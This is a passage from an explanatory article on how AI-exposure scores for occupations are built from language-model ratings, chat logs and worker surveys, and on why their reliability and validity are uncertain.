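Among workers with disabilities, who make up about 6% of the sample, employment rose by 0.89 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or by 1.10 points when the pandemic years are excluded. This was the only positive employment estimate for a subgroup that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 153 combinations of groups and outcomes. They suggest that AI tools may act as workplace accommodations for some of these workers. The spread of remote work could also explain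 the increase, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the two papers disagree about agreement

The correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 conflict with Yin's remark to Northwestern University that the models' rankings barely correlate, although both papers use the same models and rubric.

The smaller sample cannot explain the difference. The original study covered 705 occupations and the later correlations cover 682, but losing 23 occupations could not turn a weak rank correlation into one near 0.9. Scaling cannot explain it either, since it does not affect correlations.

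The type of correlation may explain a little, since Ogut and Yin correlated the scores themselves, while Yin referred to rankings. The two measures can differ when occupations form two clusters, as they seem to in the averaged scores. The kurtosis of those scores is 1.65, compared with 3 for a bell curve, 1.8 for an even spread and 1 for two equal spikes. But even if two models agreed only on which half of occupations is office work and ordered the jobs within each half at random, their rank correlation would be 0.75, much too high for the word "barely".

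A different formula is the most likely explanation. In the invented example below, Rater B labels every tool-dependent task E1, as Claude tends to do, and otherwise agrees with Rater A.

| Occupation | Rater A: E1 share | Rater A: E2 share | Rater B: E1 share | Rater B: E2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Economists | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Accountants | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
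| Clerks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Roofers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With alpha, which counts only direct exposure, the correlation between the two raters' scores is 0.49, and the correlation between their rankings is 0.30. Economists rank fourth in A's scores and first in B's. With beta, the correlation between the scores is 0.92, and with zeta the scores are identical.

Three clues suggest that the original study used alpha. Yin uses the phrase "direct exposure" in IZA World of Labor. The Financial Times reports that the models judged whether current consumer AI tools could speed up the tasks, and it doesn't mention software that someone might build later. GPT-4's 10% and Claude's 80% for economists also resemble the pattern in the example. Ogut and Yin do not state which formula they used, but correlations around 0.9 are what beta or zeta would tend to produce.

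Other researchers have also found that the formula can matter this much. Espinal Maya's index of how much AI could help with each job correlated at 0.85 with GPT-4's zeta scores but only about 0.2 with its alpha scores. The MIT researchers' ranking matched the 2023 one much less closely when they counted only E1 tasks.

Yin may also have meant only the jobs at the top of the rankings, since she was discussing which jobs are most at risk. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right, so the high correlations are not yet a good reason to trust rankings by direct exposure.

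The county result also remains unexplained. Ogut and Yin ran their regressions on individual workers, so their work does not show whether a combined score would give a positive or negative estimate across counties.

### What the combined score measures

To check the combined score, Ogut and Yin built a comparison measure that uses no AI ratings. They took 232 occupational features from O\*NET, including skills, abilities and working conditions, and found the single weighted combination that captures the most variation between jobs. Jobs that involve more written comprehension, programming and e-mail tend to score high on this measure, while those that involve more manual dexterity, strength and repair work tend to score low.

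This calculation doesn't refer to AI, but its result has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the combined exposure score. When the researchers separately chose and weighted 83 O\*NET features to predict that score, the rank correlation reached 0.96.

The researchers treat the first result as support for the combined score, since a measure that uses no language model ranks jobs in a similar order. That result also means the combined score is largely a scale from manual work to desk work. Anything that affected desk jobs differently from manual jobs after 2022 could therefore produce an employment coefficient like the one for AI exposure.

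The combined score is much more weakly linked to actual use. Across 333 occupations, it had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of workers who reported using AI at work. The usage data come from the 2024 round of the survey behind *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026).

Ogut and Yin have released combined scores for all 682 occupations, each with a range of 1.23% of the score on either side. The range comes from the calculation for regression coefficients and does not measure how much the models disagreed about a particular job. The scores also appear to be standardised so that an average occupation scores about 0. If so, an occupation near the average would have almost no range, even if one model rated it highly exposed and another barely exposed.

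### Other ways to correct the scores

Researchers can also combine raters with the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each task's most likely label from the raters' labels and their estimated error patterns. They can also use obviously related instrumental variables (ORIV), which uses one rater's scores to predict another's and keeps only the predicted part. If the two raters' random errors are unrelated, the prediction contains only what their scores have in common. For two equally noisy raters on the same scale, ORIV is equivalent to dividing the ordinary estimate by the correlation between their scores, so a correlation of 0.9 makes the estimate 11% larger.

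Ogut and Yin applied Dawid–Skene and ORIV to the four AI models' ratings and got employment coefficients of −0.296 and −0.303, close to the −0.264 from their own method. The similarity shows that the result doesn't depend much on the details of the correction. But all three methods use the same ratings and assume that the raters' errors are unrelated, so the similarity is not strong evidence that the correction is right.

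Espinal Maya used ORIV in a study of wages, with scores from two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. The coefficient on his exposure index rose from 0.080 to 0.100. He recommends pairing models from the same company because their scores correlate more closely. This is risky advice, since the closer correlation may come from shared mistakes. In his small three-model sample, Haiku's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with Sonnet's and 0.41 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the simple division rule would enlarge an estimate by a factor of 1.3 with the first pair and 2.4 with the second.

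### Errors that all the models share

The Financial Times suggests that a result deserves more confidence when different models produce it. This is reasonable if the models make different errors, but averaging their scores does not remove the errors they share.

In the earlier example, the true effect is −2. If both averages contain the same error, unrelated to employment and with a quarter of the variance of true exposure, the covariance between the averages rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the combined estimate shrinks to −1.8. If the shared error instead leads the models to overrate jobs that were growing for other reasons, and this changes the covariances with employment from −1.6 and −1.0 to +0.8 and +0.5, the estimate becomes +0.9, although the models agree with one another exactly as much as before.

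The four models could plausibly share errors. They all read the same O\*NET task statements and rubric, so a misleading statement could affect every score. Their training data probably overlap and may include earlier studies of which jobs are exposed. The AIOE is useful because people provided its ratings, but people and language models can share assumptions about which work is exposed.

Ogut and Yin tested for related errors by fitting one common factor to the four models' scores and checking the correlations that remained, which were all below 0.1. This test can detect an error that two models share and the others do not. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 might have shared a bias because both come from OpenAI, but their published correlation of 0.915 is no higher than a single common factor would predict.

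The threshold of 0.1 is easy to meet, however, if the researchers measured the remainders on the same scale as the original correlations, because the common factor accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in each model's scores. A simple fit to the published figures leaves a remainder of about 0.02 for GPT-5 with Gemini and for Claude with GPT-4. Since only about 10% of the variation is left, this means the errors of the two models in each pair have a correlation of about 0.2.

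The test cannot detect an error that all four models share, or a curve common to every source, because the common factor absorbs both. When Ogut and Yin gave all the scores in a simulation the same curve, the test detected almost no curve. They acknowledge this limit, and their reported range of 1.23% covers only differences between the sources' curves.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models share errors. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a National Bureau of Economic Research lecture by Dell and Rambachan (2026), cites a comparison of 349 models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more closely related errors, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

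Dell and Rambachan also tested models on two tasks from economic research, sorting congressional bills by topic and judging the tone of speeches about immigration. They treated human labels as the correct answers and found that errors were strongly correlated across models and prompts. They conclude that assuming independent errors, as Dawid–Skene does, is not credible. Ogut and Yin rely on a weaker assumption, but strongly correlated errors would violate it too. Neither task used exposure ratings, so the size of the shared error in those ratings is unknown.

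Researchers can calculate a range of possible results instead of a single corrected estimate. Dell and Rambachan describe a method by Chen and colleagues for calculating this range from a stated limit on how closely related the models' errors can be. Researchers can then report how closely related the errors would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

Dell and Rambachan prefer to have experts carefully label a small random sample, then use those labels to correct the AI ratings of everything else. For exposure scores, the experts would have to judge reliably how much time AI would save, but the fifteen British specialists who rated civil service tasks agreed with one another less than the AI models did. Timing workers on a random sample of tasks, with and without AI, would measure the time saved directly, but only for tools that already exist.

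## Scores compared with how workers actually use AI

Chatbot companies' logs and surveys of workers record how workers use AI, and could provide an outside check on the models' ratings. Some researchers also use the logs to build their own exposure scores.

An exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed to AI, while a rate of use is the share of its workers who use AI. For example, every economist might use AI, but for only a tenth of the job. Neither source can therefore show whether an average score of 14% or 51% is right. Records of use are better suited to testing whether the scores rank occupations correctly.

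### From conversations to occupation scores

A chat-log measure starts with a sample of conversations between users and a chatbot. An AI model matches each conversation to the O\*NET task or activity it most resembles. Researchers then count the conversations for each task and combine the counts by occupation. Yin and Ogut explain that, for Anthropic's data, software turns the conversation and every task description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the closest task. The scores still depend on an AI model's output, but the model classifies what a conversation was about rather than rating what AI could do.

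According to Bick and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers classify each message separately, using the ten messages before it as context, while Anthropic's classify whole conversations. A report that takes twenty messages to write counts twenty times in OpenAI's data and once in Anthropic's.

Microsoft's researchers also work with whole conversations, but can assign one conversation to several activities. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot and gave each occupation an "applicability" score. People used Copilot most often, and most successfully, to create, process and communicate information. Most occupations involve some of that work, so AI was applicable across many parts of the economy. The scores rose during the nine months of data, mainly because people began to use Copilot for more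 varied tasks, so a score based on chat logs can go out of date within a year.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's measure, "observed exposure", comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026). A task counts as covered only if it has an E1 or E2 label in the 2023 ratings and people use Claude for it often enough at work. An occupation's score gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day.

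Anthropic reports that computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers had 67% coverage. About 30% of workers had zero coverage, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, Claude covered 33% of tasks, compared with the 94% the 2023 ratings implied.

Observed exposure is partly based on the 2023 ratings, so it is not an independent check on them. Claude's raw traffic is a better test. Tasks labelled E1 accounted for 68% of use, E2 tasks for 29% and E0 tasks for 3%. GPT-4 had labelled about 15% of all tasks E1 and 41% E2, so the average E1 task attracted roughly six times as much use as the average E2 task. This supports GPT-4's distinction between direct and tool-dependent exposure, which is where the newer models disagreed most. However, a few computing and writing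 tasks account for much of the traffic, and the software that sorts conversations tends to favour such tasks.

Some E1 tasks don't appear in the traffic. The 2023 ratings put authorising drug refills in E1, and Anthropic's researchers consider that reasonable, but they have not observed anyone using Claude for it. Legal limits, software requirements or the need for a person to check the result may delay use.

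### A platform full of programmers

Chatbot users are not representative of the workforce. In the invented example below, AI could speed up the same share of programmers' and clerks' work, but far more programmers use the chatbot.

| | Programmers | Clerks | Cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| True exposure | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Workers who use the platform | 40 | 45 | 10 |
| Conversations per user | 6 | 6 | 1 |
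| Total conversations | 240 | 270 | 10 |
| Conversations per worker in the occupation | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Programmers look eight times as exposed as clerks, although their true exposure is the same. Collecting ten times as many conversations from the same users would not change this ratio.

Actual use is also far out of proportion to employment. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment, but Yin and Ogut attribute 32% of consumer conversations with Claude to them. Their share is 52% in enterprise data, which come from firms that connect their own software to Claude. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of consumer conversations.

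Yin and Ogut write the platform's score for an occupation as:

platform score = ψE + η + u

E is true exposure, and ψ is the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. For computer and mathematical jobs on consumer Claude, ψ is about 9.5. The term η covers differences between the tasks people bring to the platform and the tasks in their jobs, and u is random error. Yin and Ogut divide the score by ψ to correct for the mix of users.

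This correction can remove too much. In the example, dividing conversations per worker by the share of workers on the platform would give 6, 6 and 1, which are the true proportions. Chat logs usually don't show that share, so ψ has to come from the conversations themselves. Programmers have 46% of the conversations and 5% of the jobs, so their ψ is 9.2, compared with 1.15 for clerks and 0.038 for cooks. Dividing by these numbers gives all three occupations the same score, 0.52, which erases the real difference between clerks and cooks along with the false one between programmers and clerks.

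Yin and Ogut recognise this problem for scores made up only of conversation shares, which the correction turns into employment shares. They therefore focus on correcting scores that also contain other information, such as observed exposure.

### Employment estimates from different logs

Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the logs matters by running the same kind of difference-in-differences regression with ten chat-log measures. They used 13.1 million worker-year records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 and standardised every measure, so differences in scale cannot explain the results. The table shows seven of the ten estimates, in percentage points of employment per standard deviation of exposure.

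| Source of the scores | Change in employment after 2022 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer data, December 2024 | −0.116 | 0.035 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | −0.139 | 0.035 |
| Claude enterprise data, February 2026 | −0.152 | 0.033 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | 0.042 |
| Claude consumer data, February 2026 | −0.222 | 0.042 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 | 0.045 |
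| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 | 0.039 |

Leaving out the reweighted measures, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Yin and Ogut describe this as the effect of changing only the platform data, but both estimates come from consumer Claude data, from releases fourteen months apart. The occupation rankings from those two releases have a correlation of 0.85, yet 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. The regressions also cover between 8.6 and 12.3 million records, depending on which occupations each measure includes, so part of the spread in estimates may come from differences between the workers covered.

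Consumer and enterprise data from Anthropic can produce estimates with opposite signs. When Yin and Ogut put each dataset separately into the observed-exposure formula, the three consumer estimates ranged from −0.076 to −0.098 and the three enterprise estimates from +0.015 to +0.055. None of the enterprise estimates was significant, but in the February 2026 data the consumer and enterprise estimates differed by 0.131, about twice the standard error of that difference even if the estimates shared no random variation.

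Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the mix of users, since the Claude models and the method of sorting conversations are the same. The kind of use also differs, because enterprise traffic comes from firms' software as well as from people typing questions. The formula matters too, because the enterprise data give negative and significant estimates, like the one in the table, when plain conversation shares are used instead of observed exposure.

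Reweighting to match the actual workforce shrinks the Copilot estimate by 42% and the observed-exposure estimate by 93%. These percentages measure the effect of the reweighting, although Northwestern University's news page presents them as the effect of choosing a different platform. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely, which could explain why its estimate shrinks less and stays significant.

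The 93% is probably too high, because dividing by ψ assumes that an occupation's score grows in proportion to the number of its workers on the platform. Anthropic's formula counts a task as covered once its traffic passes a minimum, so ten times as many programmers would not give programmers ten times the score. Yin and Ogut use the original and reweighted estimates as bounds on the true effect, −0.14 to −0.01. To do this, they assume that η and ψ bias the result in the same direction, which they cannot test with current data.

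Two measures of actual AI use also have opposite relationships with forecast job growth. Anthropic found that occupations with higher observed exposure have slightly weaker growth projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and took this as some support for its measure. In Yin and Ogut's version of the comparison, one standard deviation more observed exposure goes with 0.70 percentage points less projected growth over a decade. When they replaced observed exposure with the share of workers who report using AI, the relationship reversed, to 1.67 points more growth.

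### Asking workers directly

That share comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 run by Bick and colleagues. Since August 2025 they have asked about individual tasks as well as overall use:

1. Respondents enter a job title, and software matches it to an official occupation.
2. They see the ten most important O\*NET activities for that occupation and select the ones they perform. The average is 4.7.
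3. Those who use generative AI at work then select the activities it regularly helps them with.

The researchers can therefore calculate what share of the people who do a task use AI for it. Chat logs cannot provide this figure because they contain no information about people who don't use the platform.

The results combine four survey rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers. Respondents come from a paid online panel, not a random sample. Bick and colleagues set quotas and weight the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey, and their data also closely match it on characteristics they did not target, such as industry. But people who join an online panel may be more comfortable with new software than others in the same job, especially in manual occupations. Respondents may also not notice AI inside other products, which would understate AI use, so the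 researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Across the four survey rounds, the rate ranged from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but the rate did not exceed 70% for any single task.

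### How chat logs misclassify work

The survey also revealed a problem with how AI models sort conversations. The table below lists the activity with the largest share of AI use in each source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct organisational operations, activities or procedures | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
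| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Collect information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |

Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as a separate activity. Many others edit, but O\*NET includes this in broader activities, such as drafting legal documents or writing up research. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data. In O\*NET, this falls under researching a topic in the professor's area of expertise. A classifier that reads only the conversation may instead label it "analyze data to identify trends", an activity that O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

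When researchers convert these counts into occupation scores, the few occupations that list a generic activity get credit for everyone else's use of AI for that activity. This would happen even if a platform's users were perfectly representative, and reweighting by occupation doesn't fix it.

The survey is also limited here because respondents can choose only from the ten activities on their screen. A professor who edits with ChatGPT, for example, can't report it as editing, so the 0.1% in the table doesn't include everyone who edits with AI.

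A few catch-all activities account for most of the disagreement. Across 332 activities, the survey's shares correlate at only 0.10 to 0.34 with those from the three platforms, and the platforms' shares correlate with one another at 0.38 at most. Rank correlations are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 with the survey and 0.62 to 0.69 between platforms. The rankings are therefore more similar than the shares themselves, as is also true of the AI models' exposure scores.

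### How well exposure scores predict adoption

Bick and colleagues compared the share of workers using AI in each occupation with several exposure scores. For the 2023 scores, they used GPT-4's original ratings and could also compare by activity. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation.

| Score | Correlation across occupations | Variation explained | Correlation across activities | Variation explained |
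|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.73 | 53% | – | – |
| Zeta | 0.70 | 50% | 0.66 | 44% |
| Beta | 0.63 | 40% | 0.58 | 34% |
| Webb's patent score | 0.48 | 23% | – | – |
| Alpha | 0.21 | 5% | 0.26 | 7% |

The AIOE, which people rated in terms of human abilities before ChatGPT existed, matched actual AI use slightly better than any of the GPT-4 scores. Webb's patent score did better than expected from its near-zero correlations with the AI models' scores, so it seems to contain some information about where people use AI.

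Alpha's poor result is surprising, because most of Claude's traffic was for E1 tasks. But the logs count conversations, so a few heavily used tasks can dominate them, while the survey counts people who use AI at all. By 2025 chatbots could also do much of the work that needed separate software in 2023. If Yin and colleagues measured exposure with alpha, as their figures suggest, they used the formula that is the weakest guide to adoption, at least with GPT-4's ratings.

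Sampling error in the survey explains little of the gap between scores and use. Adoption rates by occupation correlate at about 0.82 from one round to another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four rounds gives a reliability of about 0.95, so a score that perfectly predicted true adoption could still reach a correlation of about 0.97 with the survey average.

Some of the agreement again reflects the difference between desk work and manual work. Bick and colleagues used the zeta score to predict each occupation's adoption rate, and it often failed to distinguish between office jobs:

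| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |

The score may be right despite a gap like this. In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain in productivity outweighs the difficulty of adopting it. The difficulty may come from the task, such as when it involves confidential records, or from the worker's inexperience with AI. Medical secretaries could gain much from AI and still be unable to use it.

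Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to chance. In the survey, adoption among construction equipment operators was 61%, compared with a prediction of 20%. The authors suggest that workers in under-predicted jobs often have more freedom to decide how they work. But they included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, an adoption rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The largest gaps in a long list of occupations also tend to be ones that chance made bigger.

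The survey can also miss automation, so low adoption doesn't mean that AI has had no effect on an occupation. Anthropic ranked customer service representatives as the second most exposed occupation, partly because firms increasingly use Claude in software that does the representatives' main tasks. If a chatbot answers the customer, no representative has used AI, and a representative who lost the job is no longer in the occupation to answer the survey.

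Exposure scores are much worse at predicting what an individual worker does. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether they use AI, while zeta and the AIOE each explain only 8% to 9%. For individual tasks, the task alone explains 11% of the variation in use, but the task and the person together explain 44%. Some workers use AI for much more of their work than others who do the same tasks, and age, education, sex and race account for little of this difference.

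### Which model's ratings match use best

The Financial Times reports that GPT-4, the oldest of the four raters in Yin and colleagues' study, gave the ratings that most closely match measured use of AI. The newspaper does not give a figure or name the source of the usage data. The source matters because Anthropic's observed exposure measure is partly based on GPT-4's ratings, so any comparison with it would be biased in GPT-4's favor.

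The survey results cannot settle the question, because Bick and colleagues did not test the ratings by GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. The combined score from all four models correlated at only 0.28 with an earlier round of the survey, but a single round includes few respondents in many occupations.

Which model best matches the survey could also depend on the formula. Claude labels most tool-dependent tasks E1, so its alpha scores should resemble GPT-4's zeta scores, which predict adoption far better than GPT-4's alpha scores do. Claude might therefore match the survey better than GPT-4 when only direct exposure is counted. Researchers could test each model's alpha, beta and zeta scores against the adoption rates that Bick and colleagues have published.

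The Financial Times suggests that the newer models' ratings may reflect future use of AI. If so, they could match actual use more closely as more people adopt it. Adoption is still rising, and workers seem to use AI for more tasks as they gain experience with it. Among workers who use AI for at least one task, those who had already used it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Experience may not cause the whole difference, because earlier adopters may be keener on AI.

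The newer ratings would be better forecasts only if AI use grew fastest in the occupations that the newer models rate higher than GPT-4 did. Later rounds of the survey could show whether this happens. Even an accurate rating of what AI can do might never match use in some occupations, because limits such as the privacy rules on a medical secretary's records would still apply as models improved.

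## Whether the scores measure exposure to AI

Agreement between raters concerns reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result. Validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to. If ten people guess the weights of sealed boxes by looking at them, they may all judge by size and agree almost perfectly, but they will all overestimate the weight of a large box of feathers. The experiments that swapped models, versions and prompts tested reliability. Records of AI use can only partly check validity, because they don't show how much time AI could save.

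### How much a shared error could matter

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke and colleagues split a model's rating into four parts:

rating = G + b + δ + u

A model's score for an item combines the true exposure with three errors: one that every model makes, one typical of a vendor or version, and one specific to that model and item. Averaging the nine models gives a reliability of 0.96, but that figure does not account for the error that every model makes.

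A short calculation shows how much room this leaves for error. Let R be the reliability of the average, and let s be the share of the models' common variation that comes from b. If b is unrelated to true exposure, the correlation between the average rating and true exposure is √(R × (1 − s)). With R at 0.96, this gives:

| Share of common variation that is shared error | Reliability | Correlation with true exposure |
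|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The models would agree equally well in all four cases, so adding more models can't show which case is the real one.

### The circularity argument

Yin and her co-authors call the method circular in Northwestern University's article, because the technology under study "serves as the instrument that measures its own reach". They also argue that researchers can't update the scores by running an old rubric with a new model, because this introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores.

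The first objection is that a model may overrate itself on tasks it does badly, because it may also be bad at recognising good work on them. However, the models rarely rate themselves. When GPT-4 rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues, the models available through ChatGPT still came from the older GPT-3.5 family. Gemini and Claude, using the same rubric, judged an OpenAI model. The greater risk is probably that models learn what AI can do from what people write about it, including hype.

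This also makes the scores harder to check. As Henseke and colleagues point out, workers hear the same debates about exposed jobs that the models probably learned from. If people often talk about AI-assisted problem solving, a model could give problem solving a high score, and workers could describe their problem-solving software as AI. Less discussed uses, such as correcting grammar, might go unnoticed. The scores would then match workers' survey answers partly because both reflect the same debates.

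The second objection is that a change in scores over time may partly reflect a change in the model doing the rating. Yin and colleagues warn in their abstract against treating evolving models as "static instruments". Suppose an occupation scores 0.3 with a 2023 model and 0.6 with a 2026 model. The increase could come from better AI, a different rater or both. Researchers could separate the two by asking the newer model to rate the job twice, once assuming the technology of 2023 and once assuming today's. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, better technology accounts for 0.1 of the increase and the change of rater for 0.2. This works only if the newer model can set aside what it has learned about technology since 2023. Dominski and Lee's ratings for five stages of technological progress use a similar idea.

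### Whether a rater's knowledge of AI helps

The best reply to the circularity argument is that judging exposure to AI requires some knowledge of AI. If a newer model's training data include accounts of chatbots drafting contracts, they are relevant evidence about lawyers' work. Circularity is a reason to check the ratings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, the MIT study from November 2026, gives this reply some support. The researchers tested how well different scores separate tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a random task from the first group above a random task from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E1 or E2 in 2023, GPT-4's own scores had an AUC of 0.54. The average of seven newer models, working without added evidence, reached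 0.65.

The newer models also used an updated rubric, so their advantage may not be due to the models alone. It disappeared when whole occupations were compared, with their unaided scores having a correlation of 0.60 with Claude use, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4's. That comparison favours GPT-4, though, because Anthropic's measure of use is partly based on GPT-4's ratings.

Yin doesn't want researchers to abandon the scores. In IZA World of Labor, she still calls them useful indicators of where AI's capabilities are advancing fastest, and they can only indicate that if they have some validity.

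### GPT-4 and human raters in 2023

Human raters could score the jobs instead, but they also have to guess. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels require people who do the work or know it in depth, and their own annotators came from a narrow range of occupations.

The researchers compared the human labels with GPT-4's. The chance figures in the table below are calculated from how often people and GPT-4 used each label.

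| Score | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (E1 or not) | 80.8% | about 75% | 0.22 |
| Beta (all three labels) | 65.6% | about 39% | 0.59 |
| Zeta (exposed or not) | 82.1% | about 50% | 0.65 |

Henseke and colleagues cite this result as 66% agreement across O\*NET's 2,087 work activities. The percentage matches the original, but the original comparison seems to have used tasks rather than activities. GPT-4 labelled only tasks, and the researchers converted the human labels for activities into task scores.

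Much of the 80.8% agreement on alpha could be due to chance. People labelled about 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so they would agree on most tasks even if both had picked their E1 tasks at random. The published figures imply that both chose E1 for only about 5% of tasks, which is roughly a third of the tasks GPT-4 labelled E1. Even so, the average alpha score for an occupation was 0.14 with both sets of ratings, so two raters can report the same level of exposure while disagreeing about which tasks are exposed.

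People and GPT-4 agreed much better on whether AI could help with a task at all, once they counted added software. The authors noticed three kinds of task where the raters tended to get stuck:

- Meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help.
- Decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement or empathy.
- Tasks such as making reservations, which existing technology can already automate.

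In these cases the raters may agree about what AI can do but disagree about what should count as exposure, and knowing more about AI would not settle that disagreement.

GPT-4's ratings also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave it a second version of the rubric, it chose the same label for only 76% of tasks. The two sets of labels agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, barely more often than GPT-4 agreed with people. The researchers report that its answers were sensitive to the order of the prompt, the choice of examples, the level of detail and the definitions of key terms.

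The authors adjusted the prompt to bring GPT-4's labels closer to human labels, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence of accuracy.

In a later comparison, the rankings didn't seem to depend much on whether a person or a model did the rating. The nine-model British index has a rank correlation of 0.758 with the human-rated 2023 scores and 0.753 with GPT-4's. If language models shared a strong bias that people lacked, the index should match GPT-4's scores more closely than the human ones. The comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that people and models share.

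### Exposure to AI or cognitive work

One possible shared bias is to treat any job that involves a lot of thinking as exposed to AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, tested this across 773 occupations by comparing three exposure scores with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each job requires. He also used an older index of routine work, which economists developed to study earlier waves of computerisation.

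| | AIOE | GPT-4's 2023 scores | Webb's patent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
| Correlation with routine work | −0.33 | −0.30 | not given |
| Correlation with the AIOE | – | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Rai also compared the AIOE's separate scores for different uses of AI. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in these scores, so the AIOE ranks jobs in much the same order for each use. If the measure captured something specific to AI, different uses should affect different jobs.

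He then tested what the scores add to an analysis of wages. Occupations with higher AIOE or GPT-4 scores pay more, but among occupations that demand similar cognitive ability, those with higher scores tend to pay less. Controlling for routine work makes little difference. The wages of higher- and lower-scoring occupations also moved apart before ChatGPT, which some researchers had described as "AI foresight", but this pattern almost disappears after controlling for cognitive content.

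Rai concludes that the AIOE and GPT-4 scores largely measure cognitive work under another name. This fits Ogut and Yin's finding that O\*NET attributes alone can closely reproduce the ranking from their combined score.

But the correlations don't show that the scores are invalid. Language models work mainly with text, so cognitive jobs should score higher on an accurate measure of exposure to them. The AIOE is also built from O\*NET's ratings of human abilities, so a strong correlation with a cognitive-ability index is partly automatic.

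Rai's own figures suggest that the two scores share more than cognitive content or manual content alone. Their correlation would be about 0.60 (0.85 × 0.70) if they shared only cognitive content and 0.76 (0.91 × 0.83) if they shared only manual content, but it is 0.86. The excess could reflect exposure to AI or features of desk work that neither index captures by itself. The wage result also suggests that the scores contain more than cognitive content. If a score contained only cognitive content and random noise, the control should push its coefficient towards zero, not reverse it.

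Passing the test doesn't make Webb's patent score more valid. A column of random numbers would also pass, because it would be uncorrelated with cognitive ability and its relationship with wages wouldn't reverse. Rai acknowledges that his study doesn't test whether the patent score measures exposure to AI.

### Telling the two apart

To separate exposure to AI from a job's cognitive content, researchers need to compare jobs that demand similar thinking but differ in how much AI can help. They also need an outcome that AI would affect but other changes to office work would not, ideally measured time savings. Timing could also help. If AI is causing changes in an occupation, those changes should come after AI improves at the particular skills its workers need, such as coding or reading images.

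Henseke and colleagues ran a test with some of these features, using a British survey that asked 5,762 workers whether they used each of four kinds of technology. The researchers compared workers in the same broad class of occupation, so the results don't simply reflect the difference between professionals and labourers. The table shows how much more likely a worker was to use each technology if their exposure rank was higher by the interquartile range, the distance from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ranking.

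| Technology | Difference in the chance of using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Automated machinery | −3.7 (not significant) |
| Software that simplifies complex mental tasks | +17.8 |
| Information-sharing technology | +23.9 |
| Software with artificial intelligence | +22.6 |
| Software with artificial intelligence, after controlling for the other three | +14.9 |

The scores have no clear link to automated machinery, so they don't predict the use of technology in general. But they predict information sharing at least as well as they predict AI use, as Rai's criticism would lead us to expect. Controlling for the other technologies removes about a third of the link with AI use. The remaining two-thirds could reflect exposure to AI specifically.

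That remainder is some evidence that the scores measure exposure to AI, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers didn't control directly for cognitive ability, and workers who have heard that their job is exposed may be more likely to describe their software as AI.

### Rating tasks from retrieved evidence

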